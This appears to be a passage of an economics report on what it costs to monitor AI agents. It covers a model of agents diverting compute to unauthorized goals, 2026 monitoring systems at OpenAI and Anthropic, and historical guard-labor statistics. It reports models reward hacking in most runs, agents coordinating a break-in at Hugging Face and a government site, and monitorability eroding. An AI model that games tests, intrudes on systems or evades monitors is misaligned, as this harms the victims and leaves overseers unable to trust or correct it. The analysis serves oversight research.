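In the model, each firm owns some AI capacity and hands it to an agent. The agent uses part of it for useful work and diverts the rest to an unauthorized task, such as passing a performance test without delivering the software that the test was supposed to measure. It values both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorized task. The owner knows this but can't directly control how the agent uses the capacity. The agent diverts computing up to the point where

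share of profit people expect to keep × profit from one more unit of useful computing = score from one more unit of diversion

Prices restrain the agent through wages. If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful computing for their workers to use, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labor makes each remaining unit of useful computing more profitable. Since the agent cares somewhat about profit, it has less reason to divert the next unit. This happens without any monitoring, but it wouldn't restrain an agent that cared nothing for profit.

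A shared risk weakens the restraint. Pinter assumes that total diversion across the economy raises the chance of a loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output. The loss would reduce profits but not the agent's score. As it becomes more likely, useful work is worth less to the agent, so the agent diverts more, which raises the risk further. This feedback disappears if the loss would cut the score by the same proportion as profits.

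The two forces can produce very different outcomes even when technology and agents' preferences are the same. In one of Pinter's illustrations, where a common loss would destroy 99% of output, agents may divert about 3% of capacity or about 87%. (A third solution, at 35%, is unstable.) By Pinter's formulas, the chance of the common loss is about 14% at the lower level of diversion and 99% at the higher. If agents expect heavy diversion, they expect to gain little from useful work, so they divert heavily. If the risk rose only half as fast with diversion, the model would have a single outcome.

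Pinter chose those numbers to show that two outcomes are possible, then asked leading AI models for more realistic numbers. Their central estimates imply a single outcome with fairly low diversion, and the shared risk adds little to it "for now". Their more adverse scenarios can imply much larger losses. This is weak support for the optimistic view because the numbers are AI models' estimates of AI behavior, not measurements.

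### Paying for verification

Pinter then lets owners pay for verification, which reduces an agent's incentive to divert computing. Owners have a private reason to buy it, since diverted computing earns them nothing. Pinter finds that people aren't necessarily better off if all firms spend more on verification and keep the same AI capacity. This is true even though verification also lowers a risk that everyone shares, which might suggest that owners would buy too little of it.

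Wages are part of the reason. When every firm verifies more, agents do more useful work, so firms want more workers and wages rise. Higher wages make useful computing less profitable, so agents go back to diverting some of it. Suppose verification works by lowering the weight an agent gives to its unauthorized score. In the illustration above, with the shared risk held fixed, rising wages would then cancel about 2% of the intended reduction in diversion if diversion is low and about 14% if it is high. Most of the reduction would remain, but its benefit must still exceed the full cost of verification.

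Pinter finds a clearer gain from moving money from AI capacity to verification. If all firms make a small shift together, they can reduce diversion and the risk of a common loss without giving up useful production.

Suppose that, in the low-diversion case, every firm cuts its AI capacity by 1% and spends the savings on verification, and that this lowers the weight on the unauthorized score by 3%. By Pinter's formulas, useful computing, output and wages then stay the same, so rising wages can't cancel any of the benefit. Diversion falls from about 3% of the original capacity to about 2%, and the chance of the common loss falls from 14% to about 10%. The example assumes that the savings would buy that much verification, which depends on its price.

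No firm has enough reason to make the whole shift alone. One firm's agents are too small a part of the economy to change the shared risk, so its owner considers the computing the firm recovers but not the safety it gives everyone else. Owners will therefore pay for some verification in their own interest, but a coordinated shift can still improve on what they choose.

How effective verification must be also depends on where the economy starts. In the illustration, if verification lowers the same weight, a 13% cut is enough to end diversion when agents expect little of it. If the economy is already in the high-diversion outcome, that outcome can persist until the weight has fallen by about 27%, so verification would have to be roughly twice as effective.

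A tax on AI capacity wouldn't reliably raise welfare. In an example with two industries, Pinter finds that a small charge on capacity in one raises welfare, while a charge in the other lowers it. More capacity in one industry can make the other industry's product scarcer and more valuable, which draws that industry's agents back to useful work.

### Harm to outsiders

In Gordon and Loeb's formula, spending falls quickly when other people bear part of the loss. The bookkeeping firm spends $41,421 on protection if it bears all of its $200,000 expected loss, $22,474 if it bears three-quarters, and nothing if it bears only half, because then even the first dollar spent would save it no more than a dollar. A firm could therefore stop paying for monitoring while it still expects to lose $100,000.

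If outsiders stand to lose $600,000 on top of the firm's $200,000, the best monitoring budget for the firm and outsiders combined is $182,843, more than four times what the firm would choose.

People who share the road with self-driving cars are in the outsiders' position. The engineer Philip Koopman told a US House committee that developers of these cars have "significant incentives" to put other road users at risk by cutting corners on safety. Koopman (2023) also said that the race that matters is to make the vehicles reliable and safe, not to deploy them. A developer could agree with both statements and still deploy too early, because pedestrians, unlike passengers, aren't its customers.

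Defenders of this view can answer that courts make firms pay for harm to outsiders, as the Cruise settlement shows, but that case had an identifiable victim and a known vehicle. If an agent leaks a password that criminals use a year later at another company, the victims may never learn where the password came from. The firm running the agent then has little reason to monitor for such leaks, even if the courts work well.

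### Quality that buyers can't see

Buyers often pay more for a safer car or crib, but they need a way to tell which is safer. Suppose monitoring adds $2 to the cost of a $100 bookkeeping job and makes the job worth $4 more to the customer. Half the sellers monitor, but customers can't tell which ones. They will pay any seller about $2 extra, since there is a 50% chance of getting the better service. A seller that monitors gets the same price as one that doesn't and earns $2 less. As sellers drop their monitors, the extra payment shrinks toward zero, until nobody monitors even though every customer would have paid for it.

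A contract can solve this even if the customer never sees the monitor. Suppose 6% of unmonitored jobs contain an error, compared with 1% of monitored ones, and the seller promises to pay the customer $50 for each error. The promise costs the seller an average of $3.00 per job without monitoring and $0.50 with it. Monitoring a job costs $2.00 and saves the seller $2.50, so the seller does it even if no one checks. Customers can also take the promise as a sign of quality, because it is expensive for a careless seller to make.

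Reputation has a similar effect for a seller that wants repeat business. Both work only if errors come to light soon enough and the customer can show whose fault they were. A wrong invoice usually meets those conditions, but a security hole that nobody exploits for three years may not, because by then the warranty has probably expired and the staff who cut the monitoring may have left.

Neither remedy helps with monitoring inside an AI developer's own research lab. The lab's owners would have to value that monitoring for the research and equipment it protects.

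### Disasters larger than the firm

Suppose a firm worth $500 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the firm's expected loss is only $5 million, or 1% of its value. Under the 37% limit, it would spend at most about $1.8 million on prevention. A $20 million monitor that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the firm only $2.5 million.

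Liability insurance could narrow that gap by charging the firm every year for the risk of a rare disaster. If the firm had to carry $3.5 billion of cover, the premium would be about $35 million, leaving aside the insurer's own costs and profit. Halving the risk would cut the premium by $17.5 million. Adding the $2.5 million that the firm saves on its own account brings the total to $20 million, just enough to pay for the monitor.

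The firm probably wouldn't buy that much cover voluntarily, because its owners would be paying to protect strangers from a loss that the owners can already escape through bankruptcy. A large customer could require the cover in a contract, or the law could require it, as Catalini and colleagues propose for highly autonomous agents. Insurance would then give the firm its own reason to monitor, but only after someone else had made the cover compulsory.

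An insurer also has to know whether the firm is running its monitor. Boiler insurers sent inspectors to check the boilers. If an AI insurer can't make a similar check, it has to charge careful and careless firms the same premium. Buying cover could then reduce monitoring, because the firm no longer bears the loss and gets no discount for preventing it.

Insurance also works best when losses are independent, so that premiums from firms with no losses that year can cover the claims of the others. Losses from AI agents may not be independent. If thousands of firms run the same model, one fault could hit them all in the same week, and the losses could bankrupt the insurer as well as its customers.

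## The view that automated monitoring will be cheap, and what it costs in 2026

If monitoring cost very little, a firm would need less pressure from insurers, courts or customers to keep doing it. Some AI developers expect the cost to stay manageable because AI systems can monitor other AI systems. In its August statement, OpenAI wrote that it expects models "to soon drive most security work", including defense against other models, so that its safeguards can keep pace as models improve. Each check also costs less as computing gets cheaper, so a rival might eventually gain almost nothing by skipping it.

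But cheaper computing doesn't by itself reduce the share of computing spending that goes to monitoring. Suppose an agent uses $1.00 of computing on a bookkeeping job and its monitor uses 20 cents. If the price of computing halves, the agent costs 50 cents and the monitor 10, which is still 20% of the agent's cost. The firm is better off in one way, because it spends half as much to prevent the same $50 mistaken payment. But a rival without a monitor still spends a sixth less on computing. That gap narrows only if the monitor becomes cheaper relative to the agent.

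### Screening everything and examining little

A firm can reduce the cost of monitoring by screening everything quickly and examining only suspicious cases closely. One quick screen is a probe, or activation classifier, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity as it works. The model has already computed that activity, so the probe adds little cost. Having a second model check the agent's full record for problems costs more.

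Say the quick screen costs 1 cent for every dollar of computing the agent uses, and a close examination costs 50 cents. Examining every job would add 50% to the computing bill. If the screen flags 4% of jobs and the firm examines only those, the average cost is 1 cent plus 4% of 50 cents, or 3 cents. The overhead depends heavily on how many jobs the screen flags:

| Share of jobs flagged | Monitoring overhead, as a share of the agent's computing |
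|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 3% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 26% |

The close examination can't catch misconduct that the screen misses. If the screen catches 80% of misconduct by flagging 4% of jobs, but has to flag 20% of jobs to catch 95%, then the first 80% of misconduct costs 3 cents to find and the next 15% costs another 8 cents. A firm could save those 8 cents by making the screen less sensitive.

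Screening also saves much less when misconduct is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open-source models reward hacked in 50 to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task through a shortcut that defeats its purpose. Even a perfect screen would flag at least half of all runs, so the overhead in the example would be 26% or more. A developer could reduce this overhead by repairing tasks that are impossible or invite cheating, which Goodfire recommends anyway.

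### What developers have measured

OpenAI has built a monitor of this kind in stages. In March 2026 its system for internal coding agents reviewed sessions only after they had ended and sent suspicious ones to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). By August, probes ran on every token (a word or piece of a word) that a monitored model produced, and more expensive automated investigators examined what the probes flagged. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers, followed by a human response to the findings: probes, a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

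OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% is for the August version and is relative to the inference compute being monitored. OpenAI required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. For the stronger Astra, monitoring covered all tool use. The company said the figure varies substantially between workloads but gave no range.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the cost reflects internal research and won't be passed on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The figure therefore isn't the cost of monitoring ChatGPT. OpenAI still has to supply the computing, though. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted by thezvi that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems.

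The overhead is less than 20% of the computing for a whole training run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, which is inference, and the developer then uses more computing to adjust the model. If the attempts took 60% of a run's computing, a 20% monitoring overhead on them would add 12% to the total.

A 20% overhead can still be a lot of money for people who use agents heavily. OpenAI's heaviest users of agents use more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026). On $7,000, that overhead would be $1,400 a day, or $350,000 over 250 working days.

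Anthropic has published much lower figures for a different type of monitor. Its Constitutional Classifiers check conversations with Claude and block dangerous help, mainly with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in early 2025, added 23.7% to inference compute. A year later, Anthropic reported that a new version added about 1%. It screens every exchange using little compute and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more.

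This is good evidence that the cost of a particular check can fall quickly once engineers work on it, but weaker evidence about the cost of monitoring agents. A conversation about nerve gas is fairly short and the forbidden subject is well defined, whereas an agent that works for hours can go wrong in ways nobody listed beforehand.

Anthropic also estimated in September 2026 that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July. This figure doesn't measure monitoring overhead, because safety work is much broader than monitoring. It includes research on how to train better-behaved models, so a company could report 6% while monitoring none of its agents. The 6% is also a share of all AI research compute, whether or not anyone monitors it.

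### Claims of very cheap monitors

Goodfire, which sells tools for interpreting what happens inside AI models, claims that probes can monitor for reward hacking in real time and at scale. It calls the alternative, having a second language model judge each output, slow and "prohibitively expensive". To illustrate the scale, it cites an Anthropic investigation of security incidents that covered 481 million transcripts.

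Whether a second model is too expensive depends on how long the transcripts are. If each had 2,000 tokens, which Goodfire treats as a low figure, they would total about a trillion tokens, and reading them all would cost about $1 million at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. At 100,000 tokens each, reading them would cost $48 million. That is still less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026. However, a stronger model would cost more per token, and a company would have to keep paying as new transcripts came in.

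Research from before the 2026 incidents gives probes some support. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that asking a model to judge the text was reasonable when computing wasn't limited, but that probes could do substantially better with enough training data. The paper recommends combining a prompt with a probe if computing is available, partly because the combination needs less data. So a probe that is cheap to run may still be expensive to build, because someone has to collect and label examples of the misconduct it should detect.

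Goodfire also reports that its probes caught reward hacking that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed. If that holds for other kinds of misconduct, probes could replace some of the more expensive checks as well as select cases for them.

OpenAI's experience suggests caution about how much this would save. Its system already runs probes on every token and still costs about 20%, so most of the money presumably goes to the later stages, and a cheaper probe would save little. A better probe would cut the cost of those stages if it raised fewer false alarms, or if developers trusted it enough to act without further checks.

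### Searching the records afterward

Developers have also spent heavily on finding out what their agents had already done. OpenAI staff said at a security conference in August that the company had used 3 million GPU hours to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, equivalent to running 6,000 AI chips nonstop for three weeks. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), three infrastructure experts estimated that this computing was worth $4 million to $15 million, depending on the chips, and Forlini considered about $7 million a safe bet. OpenAI's models had scanned more than 7 billion logs, so $7 million would be about a tenth of a cent per log. OpenAI may have taken the computing from its research budget instead of buying more.

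*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a smaller effort by three outside investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third came from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, provided by the company. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on a shared message board.

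If all the credits had been spent on the transcripts, each would have cost about $300 to analyze. The transcripts were so long that the three had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". The $400,000 in credits doesn't include their own pay, but it probably overstates what the computing cost OpenAI. Forlini cites a report that the company earned a 70% margin on computing, which would put its cost at about $120,000.

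A fuller inquiry would cost more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It would also help to remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behavior changes, but that means at least partly retraining a model, which could cost far more than reading transcripts.

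OpenAI then began searching back through its records, month by month, for incidents it had missed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the records total 50 petabytes, and one person would need about 66 million years to read that much plain text. OpenAI is using AI to search the records, which costs more than $500,000 a day, and plans to use more computing as it refines the process.

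At that rate, the review costs about $15 million a month. Epoch AI estimates that in the last five months of 2025, OpenAI's products brought in about $39 million a day and used about $26 million a day of inference compute. The review would have cost 1.3% of that revenue, or added 1.9% to that compute spending. Both percentages are probably lower now if OpenAI's sales have grown.

Even at this price, OpenAI can't be reading everything closely. An archive that would take one person 66 million years to read contains about 8 quadrillion words. If a model could read a million words for ten cents, reading the whole archive would cost about $830 million, more than four years of spending at $500,000 a day. So a review after the fact also has to screen the text first and examine only part of it closely.

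Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, describes the spending as the cost of investigating security breaches, but some of it is better described as late monitoring. OpenAI's agents got into a New South Wales government website in June, for example, but the company didn't discover this until September 29. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that constantly monitoring agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". If OpenAI had caught more of these cases as they happened, it would have had less to search for later.

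### Staff and delay

The 20% figure also excludes the cost of the people who answer alarms. OpenAI's most serious alarms go to its safety, security and research teams, and the 30-minute deadline means the company needs people available at all hours. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five employees, so one post for each of the three teams would take about 15. Assuming each employee costs $400,000 a year, the total would be $6 million a year.

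For a company with OpenAI's revenue, $6 million is negligible. For a firm with $20 million in revenue, it is 30% of revenue, and the cost hardly falls if the firm runs fewer agents. Small firms would probably share a monitoring service, much as they hire an alarm company instead of night guards. But the service's staff would know each customer's business less well than the firm's own staff would, and might take longer to tell a real problem from a harmless oddity.

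Someone also has to check that the monitor works. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current activity, and has people try to find weaknesses in it. A firm could stop these checks while keeping the monitor running, and might not notice the difference until the monitor missed something serious.

Monitoring can slow an agent down a lot even when the extra computing costs little. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps of three seconds each, or ten minutes. If it has to wait one second for approval of each step, the job takes a third longer. If it waits only before the ten steps that could do serious damage, the job takes ten seconds longer. The monitor can also run alongside the agent without delaying it, but then an action may be complete before anyone can stop it.

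Longer interruptions delay the research itself. Besides the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, The News International reports a 59% cut to one class of GPU allocation at OpenAI after the summer's security failures. Both were responses to a breach, so they don't measure the cost of routine monitoring.

### Why the cost could rise

Cheaper computing can raise monitoring overhead if people still do part of the work. In the screening example, the automated checks cost 3 cents per dollar of the agent's computing. If a person also reviews one in a hundred flagged jobs, at $20 per review, that person sees one job in 2,500. The reviews add an average of 0.8 cents per job, which brings the total overhead to 3.8%.

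If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the agent costs 10 cents and the automated checks 0.3 cents, but the person still costs 0.8 cents. Total overhead rises to 11%, even though the firm pays less per job. Catalini and colleagues expect human checking to become the scarce resource for much the same reason. A firm could keep the percentage down by sending fewer cases to people, but only if the automated checks had become good enough to replace human review.

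Longer tasks also add to the monitor's work, because an action that looks harmless alone may look different beside something the agent did hours earlier. If a monitor rereads the whole record at every step, it reads 55 step records in total over a 10-step task and 5,050 over a 100-step task, about 92 times as many. Developers can reduce this by reusing earlier work or summarizing the record. The agent also has to keep track of its own longer record, so the monitor's work relative to the agent's needn't rise nearly as fast as the amount of reading.

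When agents work together, a monitor checking one of them may also have to read what the others wrote. About 1,200 agents used the message board that Wijk and colleagues studied, and around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. A monitor could not have worked out what the group was doing from any single transcript.

Agents are also becoming harder to monitor, according to the UK's AI Security Institute. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) calls an agent monitorable to the extent that it can be caught when it does something undesirable. The institute warned in May that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened. Since then it has tracked the properties that make monitoring possible while testing frontier models before release. In December it reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster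 than it had expected.

This finding about how well monitoring works also has consequences for its cost. If one check catches 90% of misconduct but only 60% with a newer model, a firm would need three independent checks to get back above 90%, which would triple the cost. The extra checks would catch less if similar models ran them and shared the errors that Catalini and colleagues warn about. A company could therefore report a steady 20% overhead for years while its monitoring caught less and less misconduct.

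### How the cost could change with capability

The falling cost of Anthropic's classifiers and the weakening that the UK institute found could both be part of one longer pattern. A safety tax function describes such patterns by showing how much a developer must invest in safety at each level of capability to keep risk acceptable. If the developer measures safety investment and capability investment in the same units, such as dollars, the safety tax is the first as a percentage of the second.

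Some problems need solving only once. After engineers had developed error-correcting codes, for example, they could use them to send data over unreliable connections at little extra cost. Other problems grow with the technology. Computer security is like this, because new software creates new weaknesses. Many problems combine the two, with a large effort to find a solution followed by a smaller cost that never goes away. In invented numbers, the safety tax might develop like this:

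| Total invested in capability | Solved once | Grows with capability | Large effort, then a lasting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| $1 billion | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| $10 billion | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| $100 billion | 0.2% | 10% | 5% |

In the "solved once" column, developers have spent $200 million on safety by the time they have spent $1 billion on capability, and they never need to spend more on safety. In the last column, they have spent $300 million on safety at that point and eventually spend $5 billion in total, even though the percentage keeps falling after its peak.

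Monitoring probably belongs in one of the last two columns. Developers can design a good probe once and share it, but somebody still has to run it on every job and update it for new models. The percentages in the table count all investment in safety so far, including research, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%, which is a running cost.

Under competition, the peak cost of monitoring matters more than the average. A firm that can afford 10% may cut its monitoring when the cost reaches 30%, even if everyone expects it to fall to 5% later. The length of the peak matters too, because investors might cover a few months of high costs but not several years. The cost could peak after AI starts doing work that people can no longer check well, but before they have other AI systems they trust to check it.

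The tax also depends on how much risk a developer accepts. Each level of risk has its own curve, and a developer that can't afford the safer one can move to a cheaper, riskier one and still do some safety work. If experts disagree about how dangerous a technology is, as they do about AI, the curves may be far apart, and a developer can defend choosing the cheaper one as reasonable.

The 2026 figures are too few to show where AI stands on any of these curves. OpenAI announced its new monitoring system about five weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, so its engineers can probably still make it cheaper, as Anthropic's engineers did with its classifiers. But OpenAI also has to use the system to monitor stronger models, which the UK institute's results suggest will take more effort.

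## How much guarding and supervision whole economies carry

Companies have only just begun to monitor AI agents, but they have paid people to watch other people for centuries. The economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev estimated that guard labor makes up roughly a quarter of the American labor force. Their total includes managers who spend little of the day watching anyone and some people who have no job, so it has to be broken down before it can be compared with the cost of monitoring AI.

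### Who counts as guard labor

Bowles and Jayadev (2004), in *Guard Labor*, start from a model of an employer who can't write a contract that specifies how hard people will work. The employer can hire supervisors to catch slackers, and can fire the ones they catch. A worker then makes an effort up to the point where

cost to the worker of a little more effort = resulting fall in the chance of losing the job × value of keeping the job

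The value of keeping a job is how much better off the worker is with it than without it. Suppose that value is $20,000, and slacking adds 5 percentage points to the worker's chance of losing the job. Slacking then costs the worker $1,000 on average. The employer could raise that to $2,000 by hiring enough supervisors to double the added risk, or by paying enough to double the value of keeping the job. Higher unemployment also raises that value, because a fired worker would take longer to find another job.

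Bowles and Jayadev include the unemployed in their total, though they guard nothing, because in their model the threat of unemployment keeps others working. They include prisoners for a similar reason, since the threat of prison backs the laws that protect property. The rest of the total consists of supervisors, police, private guards, court and prison staff, the armed forces and their civilian employees, and workers who make military equipment. Bowles and Jayadev left out people who make locks and security systems because they had no data on them.

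Supervisors are the hardest group to count. For most postwar years, Bowles and Jayadev used the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which describes over a thousand jobs, and picked those that deal mainly with people and involve supervising them. This gave 11.7% of the labor force in 1979. They checked the figure against the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's survey data for 1980, in which 10.6% of the labor force both directed the work of at least two people and could influence their pay, promotion or dismissal. Counting everyone who directed other people's work would raise the share to 19.7%. Job titles are also a poor guide, since about 15% of managers in the survey reported no supervisory authority, while two-fifths of craft workers reported some.

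### The American total

By this method, guard labor grew from 6.0% of the US labor force in 1890 to 26.1% in 2002. The third group in the table is the total minus supervisors and the unemployed.

| Year | Supervisors | Unemployed | Guards, police, military and prisoners | Total | Total without supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 0.8% | 4.2% | 1.0% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| 1929 | 1.4% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 6.9% | 5.5% |
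| 1948 | 9.8% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 18.9% | 9.1% |
| 1966 | 9.9% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 20.9% | 11.0% |
| 1979 | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 23.4% | 11.7% |
| 1989 | 13.2% | 6.3% | 5.4% | 24.9% | 11.7% |
| 2002 | 15.7% | 4.8% | 5.6% | 26.1% | 10.4% |

Without supervisors, the share only doubled, and it was slightly lower in 2002 than in 1966.

The fourfold rise also depends heavily on one jump. Between 1929 and 1948 the share of supervisors went from 1.4% to 9.8%, which accounts for about two-fifths of the whole increase since 1890. American companies changed a great deal in those years, but Bowles and Jayadev also switched sources, from census counts of managers and administrators before the war to the Dictionary of Occupational Titles afterward. The two sources agree closely in the later years that they compared, but might not have agreed in 1929. The figures from 1948 onward are more reliable. Over those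 54 years the total rose by 38%, and supervisors made up most of the increase.

Bowles and Jayadev put guard labor at roughly one in five American employees in 2002, most of them supervisors. This figure leaves out the unemployed and prisoners, since nobody pays them to monitor anything.

Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, extended the count to 2017. They define guard labor as occupations devoted to "labor extraction", or getting work out of other people, and find that its share of the labor force grew from 19.5% in 1950 to 29.4% in 2017. The 2017 share is well above one in five even though it covers only people with jobs, so the estimate depends heavily on which occupations are counted. Both studies find that the share rose.

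In 2014, Bowles and Jayadev also published a much narrower count that left out supervisors, prisoners and the unemployed, in *The New York Times*. According to (Roughly) Daily's *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, it came to 5.2 million workers, or about 3% of the labor force. The American share ranges from about 3% to 29%, depending on the definition.

Private guards are a small part of any of these totals. According to the Center for American Progress' *Low Standards Hurt Security Officers' Ability To Make Ends Meet*, the United States had 1.2 million security officers in 2023. That is about 0.7% of the labor force. Their share of the wage bill is smaller, because the median guard earned $17.03 an hour in 2022 and the typical private-sector worker earned $24.04. Managers usually earn more than the people they manage, so their share of the wage bill is larger than their share of the workforce.

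Private guards outnumber the police in the United States and Britain. According to figures collected by the Pulitzer Center, the United States has more than 1.1 million guards and around 660,000 police and sheriff's officers. Britain had 232,000 guards in 2015 and 151,000 police officers in 2016. Some businesses hire guards because a law or an insurer requires it, but many evidently pay for them because they expect guards to prevent losses to the business.

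### Managers in rich countries

Bowles and Jayadev also compared seventeen advanced economies in 2002. They had no figures for police and private guards in most of them, so they added up managers, the unemployed, the armed forces and prisoners. The total ranged from about a tenth of the labor force in Switzerland to over a fifth in Britain and the United States. In a later article quoted by Econlib (2007), they wrote that Sweden's share was less than half the American share.

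Countries with similar totals can reach them in very different ways. Greece and Spain ranked close to the United States, but both had more than twice its unemployment, while the United States had about 50% more supervisors than either.

The economist David Gordon had made the same kind of comparison in the 1990s. He described managers as a "pyramid of surveillance", in which senior managers watch junior ones, down to the supervisors who watch the workers. His "bureaucratic burden" was the number of managers and administrators divided by all employment outside farming. Vernon (2001), in *Work organisation and comparative historical statistics on the extent of the managerial hierarchy*, calculated this burden for eleven countries between 1960 and 1995. The table shows seven of these countries, beside figures for about 2002 derived from Bowles and Jayadev's comparisons.

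| Country | 1960 | 1980 | 1995 | About 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.6% | 11.1% | 13.8% | 13% |
| Canada | 9.6% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 7–9% |
| Britain | 2.8% | 10% | 17% | – |
| Norway | 4.0% | 5.5% | 7.5% | 7% |
| Sweden | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| Japan | 3.3% | 4.4% | 3.9% | – |
| Germany | 3.6% | 3.1% | 3.4% | – |

On these figures, American firms in 1995 employed about four times as many managers per worker as German firms did. The mix of industries doesn't explain the gap. In manufacturing alone, managers made up 13.8% of employment in the United States, 2.9% in Germany and 2.0% in Sweden.

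But Vernon presents the figures mainly to show how unreliable they are. Canada's share nearly doubled between 1985 and 1990, from 6.6% to 13.0%, and Britain's went from 3.8% to 10% in the 1970s. Companies don't reorganize that fast across a whole country, so the statisticians had probably changed how they sorted jobs. Each government converts its own job categories into the international ones, and the International Labour Organization, which publishes the results, has expressed reservations about them. Bowles and Jayadev had to take the American figure for 2002 from a different source, an international social survey.

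The international categories also group foremen with the workers they supervise instead of with managers. Gordon's measure therefore leaves out the people who watch workers most directly, and includes finance directors who may never visit the factory floor.

Wright surveyed workers about their own authority, which provides a check that doesn't depend on official categories. About 39% of American craft workers said they supervised others, compared with about 10% in Sweden. Among clerks, the figure was 26% in the United States and about half that in Sweden. So the difference between the two countries is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

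Supervision also varies widely among poorer countries. Bowles and Jayadev examined surveys of 626 manufacturing firms in five African countries. After adjusting for the mix of industries, they found that Zambian firms had about two and a half times as many supervisors per employee as Ghanaian firms.

### Inequality and trust

Bowles attributes many of these differences to inequality. As RealClearPolicy's *A Hidden Cost of the War on Drugs* (2017) summarizes his argument, inequality makes people trust each other less, which makes it harder for employers to get employees to act in the firm's interest, so employers spend more on supervision and protection.

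The correlations in the 2004 paper look very strong. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) Guard labor had a correlation of 0.91 with income inequality and 0.94 with income polarization, which is higher when people cluster into income groups that are far apart. For supervision alone, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.70.

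The paper plots only eight countries, though, so its correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost 0 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.71, and from 0.57 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.91. Bowles and Jayadev report that adding the other advanced economies doesn't change the basic result. But four of the eight countries are English-speaking (the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia) and the other four are the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Any other difference between those two groups, such as union strength or the generosity of welfare, could produce much the same correlation.

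Counting the unemployed as guard labor adds another problem. People without jobs usually have low incomes, so a rise in unemployment can increase both measured inequality and measured guard labor, even if no firm hires more guards.

The 2014 count avoids this by using only protective service workers. The Society Pages reproduces the comparison of 16 countries, in which those with more inequality tended to have more of these workers, and the United States had the most of both. In a 2008 chapter quoted by Phenomenal World's *Guard Labor*, Jayadev and Bowles write that guard labor is higher where political conflict is greater and lower where political institutions have more legitimacy. They suggest that continental European countries may need fewer guards because they spend more on wages and social programs.

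Petach and Wilson have the best evidence on inequality, because they compare local labor markets within one country, where national laws and job categories are the same. They find more guard labor in places with higher inequality and more racial animosity, and less where more workers belong to unions. They also find that when supervisors' share of the workforce rises, other workers' wages fall. That fits the model, in which an employer can get the same effort with more supervision and less pay.

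The correlation between inequality and guard labor doesn't show what causes what, and Bowles and Jayadev themselves wrote that their patterns are enough to "suggest questions, not answers". Inequality might lead firms to hire more managers, but managers are well paid, so hiring more of them can also make incomes more unequal. Or something else might increase both. Vincent Geloso and Vadim Kufenko have proposed a different explanation for guard labor, involving the war on drugs. Drug laws would add police and prisoners at any level of inequality, but they would hardly explain why American factories have more managers than Swedish ones.

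Less guard labor doesn't necessarily mean less monitoring, because the statistics leave out informal monitoring by colleagues and neighbors. Bowles and Jayadev point out that people in some countries may rely on this more. For example, an American kept awake by a party may call the police, while a Swiss neighbor may be more likely to knock on the door.

### The transaction sector

Wallis and North (1986), in *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970*, used a broader definition. They separated the cost of making things from the cost of exchanging them, which includes finding a buyer, agreeing on terms and checking that the other side delivers. A seller's exchange costs are all the costs that would disappear if the seller were also the buyer.

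Wallis and North treat a company as a chain of exchanges. In their example, Henry Ford in effect buys cars from the people who build them. The foremen, inspectors, clerks and managers in between help Ford arrange and check that purchase, so their wages count as transaction costs. Wallis and North totaled these wages across the economy, then added everything spent by industries that exist mainly to arrange exchanges, which they took to be finance, insurance, real estate, and wholesale and retail trade.

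By this method, the transaction sector grew from about a quarter of national output in 1870 to about half in 1970. Monitoring is only a small part of that total, which also includes, for example, the full cost of running a shoe shop, including rent and lighting. Within other companies, the total includes wages but not offices or equipment, so it is too low there.

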